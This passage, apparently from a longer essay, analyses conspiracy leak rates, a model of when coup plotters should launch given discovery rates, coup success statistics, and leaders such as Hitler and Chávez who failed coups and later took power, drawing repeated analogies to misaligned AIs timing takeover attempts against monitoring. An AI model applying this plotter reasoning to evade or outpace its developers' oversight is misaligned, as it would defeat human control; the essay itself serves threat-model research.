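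Even at the highest of these rates, a secret shared by 50 people would have only a 1.2 per cent chance of leaking in a year. Machiavelli would have given a plot of that size almost no chance of surviving. Part of the gap arises because Grimes was cautious and counted the agency's entire staff as knowing about the surveillance, since a larger number lowers *p* and so favours the conspirators. Betraying a coup is also easier than exposing a government programme. An officer only has to tell one policeman and may be promoted for it, whereas a whistleblower has to convince the public and will probably lose their career.

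On the other hand, Grimes may have overestimated *p*. He acknowledges that he took all three cases from exposed conspiracies, because the details of others are rarely known. Suppose there had been ten programmes as large and as old as the surveillance programme, and only one had been exposed. The chance of exposure within six years would then be about 10 per cent instead of 50, and *p* would be about a seventh of his estimate. Nobody knows how many such programmes there were, just as nobody knows how many coup plots were abandoned.

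The original formula also had an error. When the number of conspirators shrank over time, the calculated chance that the secret had already come out could fall. Grimes fixed this in a *Correction* a few weeks later, so that the total risk only rises. A plotter who drops an unreliable recruit may make later leaks less likely but can't undo the risk already taken.

Grimes's later paper *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* states the further assumption that leaks are independent and no more likely in the tenth month than in the first. Real plots probably leak faster near the end, when plotters prepare to act, as Scaevinus did when he had his dagger sharpened.

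### When to stop waiting

A constant rate of discovery is still a useful simplification, because a plotter can use it to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a plot has a 20 per cent chance of success if launched immediately, and each month of preparation adds ten percentage points, until success is certain after eight months. The authorities discover plots at a constant rate *h* per month. If *h* is 0.2, they find about 18 per cent of the surviving plots each month. Assume for now that early discovery and open failure are equally bad for the plotter.

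Each month of waiting adds 0.1 to the plotter's chance of success, but discovery would reduce that chance to zero, so the plotter also loses, on average, *h* times the current chance. At an *h* of 0.2, a plotter with a 30 per cent chance gains ten percentage points a month by waiting and loses six, and so should wait. At 60 per cent the loss is twelve points, and the plotter should already have moved. The gain and the loss are equal when the chance of success reaches 0.1/*h*. Here that is 50 per cent, which takes three months to reach, and by then the authorities have found 45 per cent of such plots.

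| Discovery rate *h* per month | Wait before launch | Chance of success at launch | Authorities find it first | Fails in the open | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 months | 100% | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 8 months | 100% | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 3 months | 50% | 45% | 27% | 27% |
| 0.4 | 2 weeks | 25% | 18% | 61% | 20% |
| 0.5 or more | none | 20% | 0% | 80% | 20% |

When *h* rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the authorities find plots four times as quickly, but the share they find before launch drops from 55 to 18 per cent. Plotters respond to closer watching by moving sooner, so plots that would have been discovered quietly become failed coups instead. An official who saw fewer exposed plots and more failed coups might conclude that the secret police were getting worse, even though they had improved and successful coups had fallen by more than half. At the top of the table the pattern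 reverses, because plotters wait the full eight months at either rate and better police catch more of them. The exposure rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how closely a state watches its officers.

Machiavelli gives an example of the bottom row. A letter warning the emperor Caracalla about his prefect, Macrinus, fell into Macrinus's hands. Macrinus expected more letters and had the emperor killed before they could arrive. An AI has a similar reason to hurry if it expects its developers to replace it soon. If misaligned AIs reasoned like the plotters in the table, close monitoring would produce the failed takeovers that the hopeful view depends on, while lax monitoring would produce only quiet discoveries and successful takeovers.

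Rulers can also slow a plot's growth. If they halve the monthly gain to five points while *h* stays at 0.2, the plotter moves at 25 per cent, and the outcomes are the same as when *h* is 0.4. Jonathan Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) predicts that rival security forces make it harder for soldiers to coordinate a coup. In data for 1961 to 2000, Powell found that such forces deterred coups.

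### What changes if failure is costly

These results depend on how bad an open failure is for the plotter compared with early discovery. Suppose success is worth 1 to the plotter, a failed attempt is worth −*c*, and early discovery is worth −*d*. The plotter should then wait until the chance of success reaches 0.1/*h* + (*c* − *d*)/(1 + *c*).

If the state hangs plotters in both cases, *c* equals *d*, so the second term vanishes and the timing is the same as before, but fewer people will plot at all. A plot is worth starting only if its overall chance of success, allowing for discovery, is at least *c*/(1 + *c*). When *h* is 0.2, that chance is 27 per cent, so nobody should start a plot if the loss from failure would be more than about 38 per cent of the gain from success.

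If the state retires officers it catches plotting but hangs those who rebel, plotters will wait longer, because early discovery does them little harm. With *c* at 0.5 and *d* at zero, raising *h* from 0.2 to 0.4 increases the share of plots found before launch from 72 to 78 per cent. Open failures remain rare, rising from 5 to 9 per cent. Closer watching therefore produces mostly failed coups only if plotting is punished nearly as severely as rebelling. This condition holds for an AI that its developers would delete in either case.

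A ruler can also provoke an attempt by revealing too soon that he knows of the plot. Machiavelli advised rulers to feign ignorance until they had enough force ready, and ideally to let the plotters expect a good opportunity later, because plotters who know they have been discovered have nothing left to lose. When the Roman consul Rutilius learned that two legions were plotting to seize Capua, he announced that the legions would stay there, and the soldiers relaxed until they noticed him moving one legion away. In the original model with *h* at 0.2, plotters who launched as soon as they were discovered would have about a 34 per cent chance of success on average, though less if troops were ready for them.

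Some real plotters wait far longer than three months. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist, has interviewed many coup participants. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), he recalled that some told him convincingly they had acted because an elected leader was becoming less democratic. He then found that they had been plotting, or at least entertaining the idea, for years. If *h* were 0.2, fewer than one plot in a hundred would survive for two years, so these officers had probably told hardly anyone. They may have acted when they did only because their chances looked good at that moment.

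### Why about half of coups succeed

*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) gives totals from six coup datasets, in which between 40 and 51 per cent of coups succeeded. The lowest rate comes from Marshall and Marshall, who count a coup as successful only if the plotters hold power for a month, and one of the highest comes from Singh, who requires only a week. Singh's definition, quoted in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson, 2016), also excludes conspiracies, so his rate covers only launched coups.

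*When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) argues that success rates near one half reflect plotters' attitude to risk rather than the strength of the regimes they attack. Plotters choose when to launch, and they do so as soon as their prospects justify the risk of execution. If a regime grows stronger, plotters reach that point less often, so there are fewer coups, but those that still happen are about as likely to succeed as before.

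The odds that plotters will accept depend on what they stand to gain and lose. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, calculate that a potential participant should join if the chance of success is at least 1/(1 + *b*/*k*), where *b* is the benefit of winning and *k* the penalty for losing. This threshold is 25 per cent if the benefit is three times the penalty, and 75 per cent if the penalty is three times the benefit. On Capozza's argument, a success rate near one half would suggest that plotters regard the benefit and the penalty as about equal.

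Trends over time fit this argument fairly well. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* counts about a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s, about half of them successful, and four or five a year after 2010. Baker and colleagues found that the success rate stayed comparatively stable between 1950 and 2021 while attempts declined modestly. However, Quartz's *Coups d’etat have become less common but more successful* reports that Powell and Thyne's 2011 paper found the success rate rising, so it may not have been as constant as Capozza suggests.

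The 45 per cent success rate that Baker and colleagues use also seems to mix coup attempts with exposed plots. They classified 198 cases as weak attacks because the Cline Center, the source of their data, had marked them as conspiratorial. None succeeded. Given how the Cline Center defines a conspiracy, these cases are almost certainly exposed plots and not feeble coups. Excluding them raises the success rate to 59 per cent (376 of 641 cases).

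Even an accurate success rate might not show what risk plotters accept. Suppose plotters launch once their chance of success reaches 40 per cent, but for half of them a sudden opportunity, such as a president's trip abroad, raises it straight from 30 to 70 per cent. On average 55 per cent of their coups will succeed, although all of them would have accepted 40. Or suppose they launch once they believe their chance has reached 70 per cent, but they overestimate it by 20 points. Half of their coups will succeed, so they will look bolder than they meant to be.

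The waiting model offers another explanation for the same figure. A plotter whose chances are improving should not necessarily launch as soon as a coup is worth the risk, because waiting another month may make success much more likely. In the model, half of launched coups succeed when *h* is 0.2, whatever the penalty for failure, provided that the penalty for discovery is the same and plotting is still worthwhile. A success rate of one half could therefore reflect how quickly plots grow and how quickly police find them, as well as how much plotters fear punishment.

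### Officers join the side they expect to win

Both explanations assume that plotters can estimate their chances, which depend heavily on what other officers do in the first few hours. Singh's 2014 book *Seizing Power* centres on this. According to Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Singh described a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer wants to be on the side that most of the others will choose. He rejected the idea that it is a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins. Most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana said that they wanted to end up with the winner and keep their soldiers out of a pointless fight, and that their political beliefs had little to do with their decision.

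Suppose an army has ten garrisons, and the commander of the first one rebels. The second commander will join if one garrison has rebelled, the third if two have, and so on up to the tenth, who will join if nine have. The whole army then joins the revolt. But if the second commander were slightly more cautious and waited for two garrisons to rebel, nobody would join and the first commander would go to prison. A plotter would struggle to tell these two armies apart in advance. Even with the more cautious commander, the coup would succeed if the rebel persuaded him that another garrison had already joined.

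Singh called this "making a fact", which Australian Outlook describes as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already defected. This tactic explains why plotters rush to the radio station, and why Singh thinks they should use the broadcast to announce that they have won instead of explaining their grievances. Defenders can use it too. Singh told WNYC Studios that King Juan Carlos of Spain defeated the 1981 coup by appearing on television in military uniform to oppose it. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters lost confidence in their own troops and called off the attack on parliament.

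If Singh is right, a coup gains most of its strength after it starts. A plotter then needs only enough people to seize a few visible places and look like a winner, so Machiavelli's advice to tell few people is more practical for coups than it first appears. The outcome would also depend less on preparation and more on a few hours of confusion. Brian Klaas, who had studied coups for over a decade, admits in Forking Paths' *Why the Russian Coup Plot Failed* that he had no idea how Yevgeny Prigozhin's 2023 march towards Moscow would end.

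Orbach thinks Singh leaves out too much. Seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his data begin in 1950. In Germany in July 1944, both sides believed that soldiers loyal to Hitler would not follow the plotters while he lived, so once it was known that he had survived the bomb, the plotters could not credibly claim that everyone supported them. In Japan in February 1936, some undecided officers were starting to think the rebels would win until the emperor, whom they considered divine, ordered the army to crush the revolt. Turkish rebels took over a television station in 2016, but President Erdoğan addressed the nation through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

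The German and Japanese cases partly fit Singh's theory, since loyalty to Hitler or the emperor was one thing officers used to predict what others would do. The 1967 plot in Ghana fits less well. Beth Rabinowitz points out in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* that the plotters gained control of the messages officers heard, but loyal mid-ranking officers still arrested them.

Researchers also disagree about whether having more people helps a coup succeed. Capozza argues that influence comes from arms, command and closeness to the ruler, and that numbers add nothing in themselves. In the data that Baker and colleagues used, 71 of the 82 coups marked as popular succeeded (87 per cent), compared with 55 per cent of those that were neither popular nor conspiratorial. But crowds tend to cheer a winner, so some coups may have been marked as popular because they succeeded.

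Capozza adds that fear can push officers to choose a side quickly, because the winners purge the losers. A reputation for brutality therefore helps plotters, but if they seem too brutal, nobody wants to help them into power.

### Generals and captains

If success depends on appearing to have won already, senior officers should do better than junior ones, because they have connections throughout the army and other officers expect people to obey them. Albrecht and colleagues tested this with 477 military coups between 1950 and 2017. They classified the leaders by political position instead of formal rank, because many armies promote officers so freely that a general may have little influence. Elite officers were military insiders in the government or at the top of the armed forces, and combat officers were all the others. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel when he led coups in Egypt in 1952 and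 1954, but the first counts as a combat officers' coup and the second as an elite coup, because by 1954 he belonged to the ruling junta.

| Leaders | Coups | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite officers | 191 | 146 | 45 | 76% |
| Combat officers | 286 | 83 | 203 | 29% |
| All | 477 | 229 | 248 | 48% |

The familiar success rate of about one half is thus an average of two very different rates. If Capozza is right that success rates measure the risks plotters accept, elite officers behave as if losing were about three times as bad as winning is good, while combat officers behave as if losing were less than half as bad as winning is good. That is plausible, since a defence minister already has a lot to lose. Alternatively, the two groups may be equally willing to take risks, but combat officers, being more junior, must recruit more people to have any chance and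 so have to move before somebody talks.

Outsiders, in this case combat officers, led 60 per cent of these coups, even though fewer than a third of their attempts succeeded. Machiavelli had expected people without rank or access to the prince to curse the tyrant in private and wait for somebody more important to come forward. The coup figures are some of the best human evidence for the view that weak plotters move too soon. But failed coups reveal less about the plotters most likely to succeed, because combat officers led 82 per cent of the failures while elite officers led 64 per cent of the successes. A ruler who studied only the failures would learn mainly about captains and colonels, although the greater danger came from people in the cabinet.

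Those people may also give less warning. In the waiting model with *h* at 0.2, a plotter who starts with a 75 per cent chance is already past the point where waiting is worthwhile, and should move at once, before the police have anything to find. Machiavelli told princes to be more afraid of the friends they had favoured than of the men they had wronged, because the friends had the opportunities. Albrecht and colleagues' figures support him on who succeeds, but they cover only launched coups, so they can't show whether rulers catch a smaller share of plotting generals than of plotting captains.

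## Leaders who failed once and later took power

Captains and colonels lead most failed coups, and most of these officers never govern. But Hitler, a former corporal, and Hugo Chávez, a lieutenant colonel, both led failed coups and later took power. In both cases the state had already arrested the man, knew roughly what he wanted and had years to stop him. Their careers show that a failed takeover does not always end the danger.

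### Hitler, 1923 to 1933

Bavaria's government had plenty of warning before Hitler attempted a coup in November 1923. Ziegler's *Beer Hall Putsch (Hitlerputsch), 8-9 November 1923* reports that rumours he was planning one circulated as early as 1922. In January 1923 the authorities let the Nazi Party hold a national rally in Munich after he promised not to attempt a coup, and on 1 May his followers, some of them armed, marched against the trade unions. Hoser's *Nationalsozialistische Deutsche Arbeiterpartei (NSDAP-National Socialist German Workers' Party), 1920-1923/1925-1945* records that Prussia banned the party in November 1922 and that every other German state except Bavaria had done the same by the autumn of 1923.

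The Bavarians best placed to stop Hitler were considering something similar. In September 1923 the Bavarian government gave Gustav von Kahr almost dictatorial powers. He worked closely with Otto von Lossow, who commanded the army in Bavaria, and Hans von Seisser, the head of the state police. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Beer Hall Putsch (Munich Putsch)* explains that the three men publicly called for a march on Berlin but privately hoped that others would take the risk of overthrowing the republic.

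People therefore knew what Hitler intended, but not when he would act. He and a few others drew up the plan on 6 November and chose the 11th for the coup. They moved it forward to the 8th because Kahr was to speak in a beer hall that evening, with Lossow, Seisser and several ministers in the audience. The police had at most two days to discover the plan, so the plotters followed Machiavelli's advice to tell people late about as closely as a coup can.

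Hitler was also in a hurry. Ziegler writes that he felt the leadership of the nationalist movement slipping away to Kahr, and Hoser adds that his poor and militant supporters expected him to act on his speeches. Ziegler thinks striking early probably contributed to the failure. Fear of being overtaken by a rival is one motive that might push a weak AI into a premature attempt.

Hitler fired a pistol into the ceiling, took Kahr, Lossow and Seisser into a side room and made them agree to join him. He needed their authority because he had no other way to bring in the army and the police. Later that evening he left to deal with trouble at a barracks, and his most famous ally, General Erich Ludendorff, let the three men go, trusting them to do their part. Instead they called in troops and police, which the plotters couldn't prevent because they had not secured the city's communications. Four ministers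 who had missed the meeting announced that the government was still in office.

For an hour or two Hitler had done what Singh recommends and persuaded people that he had already won, but he could not keep up the impression once the three men were free to contradict it. The next day he led about 2,000 followers into the centre of Munich, where the police stopped them in a gunfight. Accounts of the death toll differ, partly because two of the rebels died elsewhere in the city. *Der Hitlerputsch (1923)*, from German History in Documents and Images, gives a total of 20: fifteen rebels, four policemen and a passer-by, whom the Nazis later claimed as a martyr.

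The failed putsch revealed much about what Hitler and his allies would do with power. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum describes their plans to crush all opposition, exclude Jews from political life, and send people they considered dangerous or useless to concentration camps. The Nazis did all of this within two years of taking power in 1933. Hitler also stood by his aims in court. In his closing address, printed as *Hitler's Speech at the Putsch Trial (February 1924)*, he told the judges that he had resolved to destroy Marxism and that the army he and his allies had formed was growing by the day.

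The national government had wanted to try Hitler in Leipzig, but Bavaria kept the case in Munich, before a judge who sympathised with the defendants. Koch describes in *Anmerkungen zum Hitler-Prozess (1924)* how the judge let Hitler lecture the court on world politics and seldom interrupted. The court found him guilty of high treason, imposed the minimum sentence of five years of comfortable "fortress confinement", and recommended releasing him after six more months.

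Hitler was still an Austrian citizen, and the law required the court to expel a foreigner convicted of this crime. Koch notes that Hitler's only request to the judges was to let him stay. They agreed, reasoning that the law could not have been meant for a man who thought and felt as German as he did. A leading criminal lawyer wrote at the time that the decision was no longer justice but arbitrary rule. Bavaria later tried to deport him, but Austria wouldn't take him.

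Hitler dictated the first volume of *Mein Kampf* in prison and was released on 20 December 1924, about 13 months after his arrest. Koch thinks that a long sentence would very probably have prevented both the Second World War and the Holocaust. Nobody can test that claim, but it is hard to think of a state that missed an easier chance to prevent a disaster.

The putsch made Hitler, until then a local agitator, known across Germany, though many people thought the danger had passed. The journalist Jesse Greenspan quotes *The New York Times* as declaring that the putsch "definitely eliminates Hitler and his National Socialist followers". In Bavaria's state election of April 1924, five days after the verdict, an alliance that included a substitute for the banned Nazi Party won 17 per cent of the vote, and twice that share in Munich.

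According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, Hitler concluded from his failed coup that he could not overthrow the republic if the army and the police opposed him, and that he needed sole control of his movement instead of a coalition. He planned to use the republic's freedoms to win votes and then destroy it from within. He promised Bavaria's new leader, Heinrich Held, that he would keep to the constitution, and the authorities lifted the ban on his party in early 1925.

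The authorities noticed that Hitler had not become a moderate. On 27 February 1925 he refounded the party in the beer hall where he had launched the coup. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Adolf Hitler Gives a Speech upon the Reestablishment of the Nazi Party*, he told the audience that either the enemy would walk over their dead bodies or they would walk over the enemy's. Bavaria responded by banning him from speaking in public, but it let the party continue and lifted the ban after two years.

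In 1928 this leniency still looked harmless. *30. Januar 1933* (Bundestag, 2008), a briefing by the German parliament's research service, puts the Nazi share of the national vote at 2.6 per cent that year. It rose to 18.3 per cent in September 1930, after the Depression had begun, and to 37.3 per cent in July 1932, before falling to 33.1 per cent that November. Hitler was still famous from his trial, but for most of the 1920s this won him few votes. The historian Volker Ullrich argues that the events of 1923 did not lead directly to those of 1933, in an issue of essays on 1933 published by Germany's federal agency for civic education (bpb, 2023).

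Hitler more or less kept his promise to seek power legally, but he said openly that it would bind him only until he took power. In September 1930 he gave evidence at the trial of three army officers accused of forming Nazi cells. Weimarer Republik's *The Weimar Republic*, a timeline of the period, records that people called his testimony the "oath of legality" because he professed to seek power only by constitutional means. Time's *GERMANY*, a contemporary report, quotes him as adding that his party would then mould the state into whatever form it thought necessary, and when asked what form, he predicted that heads would roll.

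Prussian officials also had evidence that the Nazis' commitment to legality was conditional. JTA's *Jewish State Official Appears for Prussian Government Against Hitler Before Supreme Court* describes a case in Leipzig over police raids on Nazi offices, in which Prussia's representative cited public statements by three Nazi leaders. They had said that Hitler's run for president was the last attempt to gain power legally, and that the stormtroopers would use force if it failed. Hitler lost the election in April 1932, and no such uprising followed.

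The politicians who brought Hitler into government knew most of this, but they misjudged how well they could control him. In January 1933 the former chancellor Franz von Papen negotiated a cabinet in which conservatives would outnumber Hitler and two other Nazis. But according to the Bundestag briefing, one of those two became interior minister and the other took charge of the Prussian police, the largest force in the country. President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January.

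Rossol and Ziemann (2023) describe in *Ausnahmerecht, Gewalt und Selbstgleichschaltung* how quickly the containment broke down. After a fire at the parliament building on 27 February, the government suspended basic rights. The Nazis won 43.9 per cent of the vote on 5 March. On 23 March parliament passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament. The communist deputies were in custody or in hiding, and only the Social Democrats voted against the act. By mid-July the Nazi Party was the only legal party.

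### Chávez, 1982 to 1998

Chávez plotted for much longer before he acted. On 17 December 1982, he and a few fellow officers swore an oath based on one by Simón Bolívar, the hero of Venezuela's independence, and formed a secret group inside the army. He taught at the military academy, where he could recruit cadets long before they commanded troops. The group gained support after February 1989, when soldiers killed hundreds of people while suppressing riots over price rises.

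Chávez's superiors became suspicious of him well before the coup. In the mid-1980s they posted him to a remote town near the Colombian border. In December 1989 they detained him and several other majors over an alleged plan to kill the president, Carlos Andrés Pérez, but released them for lack of evidence. General Carlos Peñaloza, who commanded the army until 1991, later said he had warned Pérez about the conspirators but Pérez had not taken him seriously. In August 1991 Chávez received command of a paratrooper battalion.

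Discovery does not always end a plot. Senior officers learned about Chávez's group several times, but they never had enough proof, or enough agreement among themselves, to break it up. Venezuelan democracy had also lasted since 1958, so rumours about discontented majors may not have seemed very alarming. The conspiracy survived for nine years partly because its members faced such mild consequences when they were found out.

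By late 1991 several of the conspirators commanded battalions, but routine transfers would eventually end those commands. Some impatient captains were threatening to go ahead alone. Chávez and the other leaders chose the night of 3 February 1992, when Pérez was due to fly home from a conference in Switzerland and they could seize him at the airport.

On the day of the coup, a captain assigned to help take the military academy revealed the plan to its director. The defence minister, Fernando Ochoa Antich, went to the airport with guards to meet President Pérez, who got away safely. Rebel armoured vehicles attacked the presidential palace around midnight, but Pérez escaped by another exit, reached a private television station and told the country he was still in charge. The rebels had taken the state television station and brought a recorded appeal from Chávez, but reportedly failed to broadcast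 it because the tape was in the wrong format.

The rebellion went better outside the capital. In Maracaibo, the second-largest city, Lieutenant Colonel Francisco Arias Cárdenas captured the state governor. Chávez spent the night in a military museum near the palace, with poor communications and without the support he had expected, and he surrendered in the morning. The official death toll was 32.

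To prevent more fighting elsewhere, the generals let Chávez appear live on television and ask the remaining rebels to surrender. Pérez had reportedly wanted the army to record and edit the statement first. Chávez spoke for little more than a minute. He said the rebels had not achieved their objectives "for now" (*por ahora*), and he accepted responsibility for the failure. Both remarks impressed viewers who were tired of politicians' excuses, and *por ahora* became a slogan.

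Chávez's failed coup revealed how much of the officer corps was disaffected, but the public learned less from it about what he would do with power than it had from Hitler's. From prison, he and his comrades called for a special assembly to write a new constitution. That was a warning of sorts, since he did this in 1999, but many law-abiding Venezuelans also wanted constitutional reform.

The arrests didn't prevent a second attempt. On 27 November 1992, while Chávez was still in prison, other officers, mainly from the navy and air force, launched a larger one. This time the rebels managed to broadcast a video of him. Their aircraft bombed targets in Caracas, and about 172 people died before the government regained control. Pérez had received a clear warning nine months earlier and had stayed in office, but he had not regained the loyalty of his forces.

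Meanwhile, politicians had discovered how popular the February rebels were. Hours after the first coup, the former president Rafael Caldera told parliament that people would hardly sacrifice themselves for a democracy that could not feed them. He won the presidency in December 1993, after parliament had removed Pérez over the misuse of public funds. In March 1994 Caldera had the case against Chávez dropped. No court had convicted Chávez, so this was not a pardon, though people usually call it one. He left prison after nearly 26 months with no sentence that might have barred him from office, but he had to leave the army.

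Chávez was slower than Hitler to accept elections. He toured the country urging people not to vote, while Arias Cárdenas won the governorship of the state where he had led the rebels. In 1997 Chávez changed his mind and founded a party. Early in 1998 he was still far behind in the polls, but low oil prices were hurting the economy and voters had lost faith in both traditional parties. On 6 December he won 56 per cent of the vote, against 40 per cent for his main opponent.

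### Does an election victory count as a seizure of power?

German historians have long argued over whether to call 1933 a seizure of power or a transfer. According to the Bundestag briefing, reactionary politicians who had already begun to destroy democracy handed power to Hitler. Rossol and Ziemann accept that the handover looked legal but still think "seizure" is justified, because the Nazis then rebuilt the state and used mass violence against their opponents. By the end of 1933 the regime had probably arrested more than 80,000 people, and at least 500 had died.

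One of the two descriptions fits January and the other fits February to July, so they conflict less than they seem to. If a researcher has to give the seizure a single date, 23 March is more defensible than 30 January.

The dispute over Chávez is harder to settle. He won a free election, which nobody serious calls a coup. He then called a referendum on electing an assembly to write a new constitution. The old constitution made no provision for this, but the Supreme Court allowed the vote, and large majorities approved both the assembly and, later, the new constitution. Chávez's defenders add that he won several more elections and accepted defeat in a 2007 referendum. They argue that his opponents were the ones who tried to seize power, when they removed him for two days in April 2002.

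Critics argue that Chávez gradually removed the checks on him after he was elected, and that no single event marks the point at which he seized power. His allies took more than 120 of the assembly's 131 seats on a far smaller share of the vote, and the assembly claimed authority over both parliament and the judges. In 2004 his supporters enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new places with sympathisers. He refused to renew the licence of a hostile television station, and in 2009 he won a referendum that abolished limits on the number of terms he could serve.

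Hugo Chávez's 1998 election victory should not be counted as a successful coup. But he does belong in a study of whether a public failure and a prison term keep someone from power, since they did not stop him and probably helped him. A researcher who calculates a later-success rate should say whether it counts only successful coups or any later rise to power.

### Louis-Napoléon and Castro

Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, Napoleon's nephew, failed twice to seize power in France. In October 1836 he tried to start a revolt in Strasbourg, where he had won over the colonel of an artillery regiment and expected the rest of the garrison to follow. An infantry regiment arrested him within hours. King Louis-Philippe's government didn't want a sensational trial, so it put him on a ship to America, and a jury then acquitted his accomplices. In August 1840 he landed at Boulogne with some fifty followers and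 tried much the same thing, with even less success. This time he was sentenced to life imprisonment and held in a fortress at Ham, in northern France. He studied and wrote there until May 1846, when he escaped disguised as a workman.

Louis-Napoleon might have remained an eccentric exile if the revolution of February 1848, in which he played no part, had not overthrown the king. That December about three-quarters of the voters chose him as president of the new republic. The constitution did not allow him a second consecutive term, and parliament failed to amend it. On 2 December 1851, having put allies in charge of the army and the Paris police, he dissolved parliament and arrested his leading opponents. A year later he became Emperor Napoleon III. The 1851 coup, his third attempt to take power, succeeded largely because the officials he would once have had to win over now took orders from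 him.

Fidel Castro was a young lawyer when he led about 160 people against two army barracks in eastern Cuba on 26 July 1953. He told most of them the target only hours beforehand, and the plan did not leak. The main group met a patrol outside the Moncada barracks in Santiago and lost surprise. Soldiers murdered dozens of the prisoners, but the lieutenant who captured Castro a few days later refused to let his men shoot him. Castro defended himself in court with a long speech that his supporters later circulated as *History Will Absolve Me*. The court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

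In May 1955 the dictator, Fulgencio Batista, freed Castro under an amnesty after a public campaign for the prisoners' release. Castro had served less than two years. He went to Mexico and returned by boat in December 1956 with 81 companions. The army killed, captured or scattered most of them within days, but about twenty regrouped in the mountains and began a guerrilla war. Batista fled on 1 January 1959. By then his army was unwilling to fight and the United States had stopped sending it weapons.

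### What the four cases have in common

| | Hitler | Chávez | Louis-Napoléon | Castro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt | Munich, 1923 | Caracas, 1992 | Strasbourg, 1836; Boulogne, 1840 | Santiago, 1953 |
| Source of wider fame | Trial | Television | Family name, then two trials | Trial |
| Punishment | Five years | None; case dropped | Exile; then life in prison | 15 years |
| Time in custody | 13 months | 26 months | Nearly six years, then escape | 22 months |
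| Crisis that followed | Depression | Economic decline, discredited parties | Revolution of 1848 | Collapse of support for Batista |
| Way back | Votes, appointment, emergency powers | Election | Election, then a coup as president | Guerrilla war |
| Time from last failure | 9 years | 7 years | 11 years | 5½ years |

These leaders generally survived, became famous, got out of prison early and returned by another route. Louis-Napoléon fits this pattern least well, because he escaped from prison at Ham and was already well known because of his uncle. His accomplices' trial in 1837 also took place without him. The other three fit closely, and Hitler and Castro both ended their speeches in court by appealing to the judgement of history.

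The four parts of this pattern are not equally informative. Survival was bound to appear in every case, because a leader who died could not later take power. Survival often depended on luck. Two of the men who helped Hitler plan his coup, Max Erwin von Scheubner-Richter and Theodor von der Pfordten, died on 9 November 1923, and one lieutenant saved Castro's life.

Fame was not enough to bring a failed coup leader to power. Ludendorff was far better known than Hitler in 1923, marched beside him, and was acquitted at trial. Hoser records that he won 1.1 per cent of the vote when he ran for president in 1925. Arias Cárdenas had more success than Chávez on the night of their coup and reached elected office first, but he lost heavily when he ran against Chávez for president in 2000.

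Officials often free a prisoner early because he is already popular. Caldera had good electoral reasons to release Chávez, and Batista released Castro under public pressure. If popularity led to both the release and the later success, a longer sentence might have made less difference than it seems, and it might have made the prisoner a more effective martyr. Hitler's early release was probably still a great mistake, even given that risk.

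All four men eventually gave up the method that had exposed their weakness. Hitler stopped trying to overpower the army, and Castro stopped attacking large barracks. Only Louis-Napoleon repeated his original method, at Boulogne, and he failed again. A government that had prepared only for another attempt of the same kind would have been unprepared for the one that succeeded.

All four also needed a crisis they had not caused. Hitler had been free for almost five years when the Depression began, and his party was still tiny. Louis-Napoléon was living in London when Parisians overthrew the king. Each man's earlier failure had made him one of several well-known people who might take advantage of the crisis.

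The delays were long, too. A five-year window would miss all four successes, and even a ten-year one would miss the coup of 1851.

### Leaders who failed and never came back

This section includes these four leaders because they later took power, so nobody can learn from them how often failure leads to success. Ziegler lists six other risings in Germany between 1919 and 1923, four by communists and two by the radical right, and few people outside Germany could name them all. Major Bruno Ernst Buchrucker led one of them five weeks before the Beer Hall Putsch. He too was sentenced to prison and released early, but he never came close to power. If Hitler had never taken power either, the Beer Hall Putsch would probably be about as well known as Buchrucker's rising.

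Ernst Thälmann is a closer match for Hitler. He helped lead the communist rising in Hamburg in October 1923, two weeks before Hitler's putsch. He survived, the government soon lifted the ban on his party, and he turned to elections. He became the party's leader and ran for president in 1932, during the same Depression, winning almost five million votes. Up to then he fit almost all of the pattern, but Hitler, who also fit it, took power instead. The Nazis arrested Thälmann in March 1933 and murdered him in 1944.

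Even in this small group, the number who later took power depends on how one counts. Wilhelm Pieck, for example, took part in the communist rising of January 1919 and became president of East Germany 30 years later, but only because the Soviet army had occupied the country and put his party in charge.

General Claude-François de Malet got a second chance to overthrow Napoleon and failed. The French authorities had imprisoned him in 1808 for plotting against the emperor, then moved him to a private clinic in Paris. In October 1812, while Napoleon was in Russia, Malet escaped and showed officers forged papers announcing the emperor's death. Some of them believed him and helped him arrest the minister of police. Then an officer at the garrison's headquarters saw through the forgery, and a firing squad shot Malet within a week. Much like Louis-Napoléon later, he had escaped from custody after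 a failed attempt and changed his method.

Studying only the failed plotters who later took power can make releasing them look more dangerous than it is. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 200 people lead failed coups and survive the day. The authorities free 160 of them within six years, and execute the other 40 or hold them for longer. Eight of the 160 later take power and none of the 40 does. Although 95 per cent of those released never take power, someone who studied only the eight would find that they had all left prison early, and might conclude that releasing a failed plotter is nearly always disastrous.

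Now suppose that two of the 40 also take power, after serving long sentences. The later-success rate is then 5 per cent in both groups, so early release makes no difference. Eight of the ten successful leaders still left prison early, because most failed leaders did. A writer who picked four of the ten at random would have a one-in-three chance of choosing only leaders who had been released early, and it would then look as if every later success followed an early release.

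| Invented leaders of failed coups | Number | Later took power in the first version | Later took power in the second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free within six years | 160 | 8 (5%) | 8 (5%) |
| Executed or held for longer | 40 | 0 | 2 (5%) |

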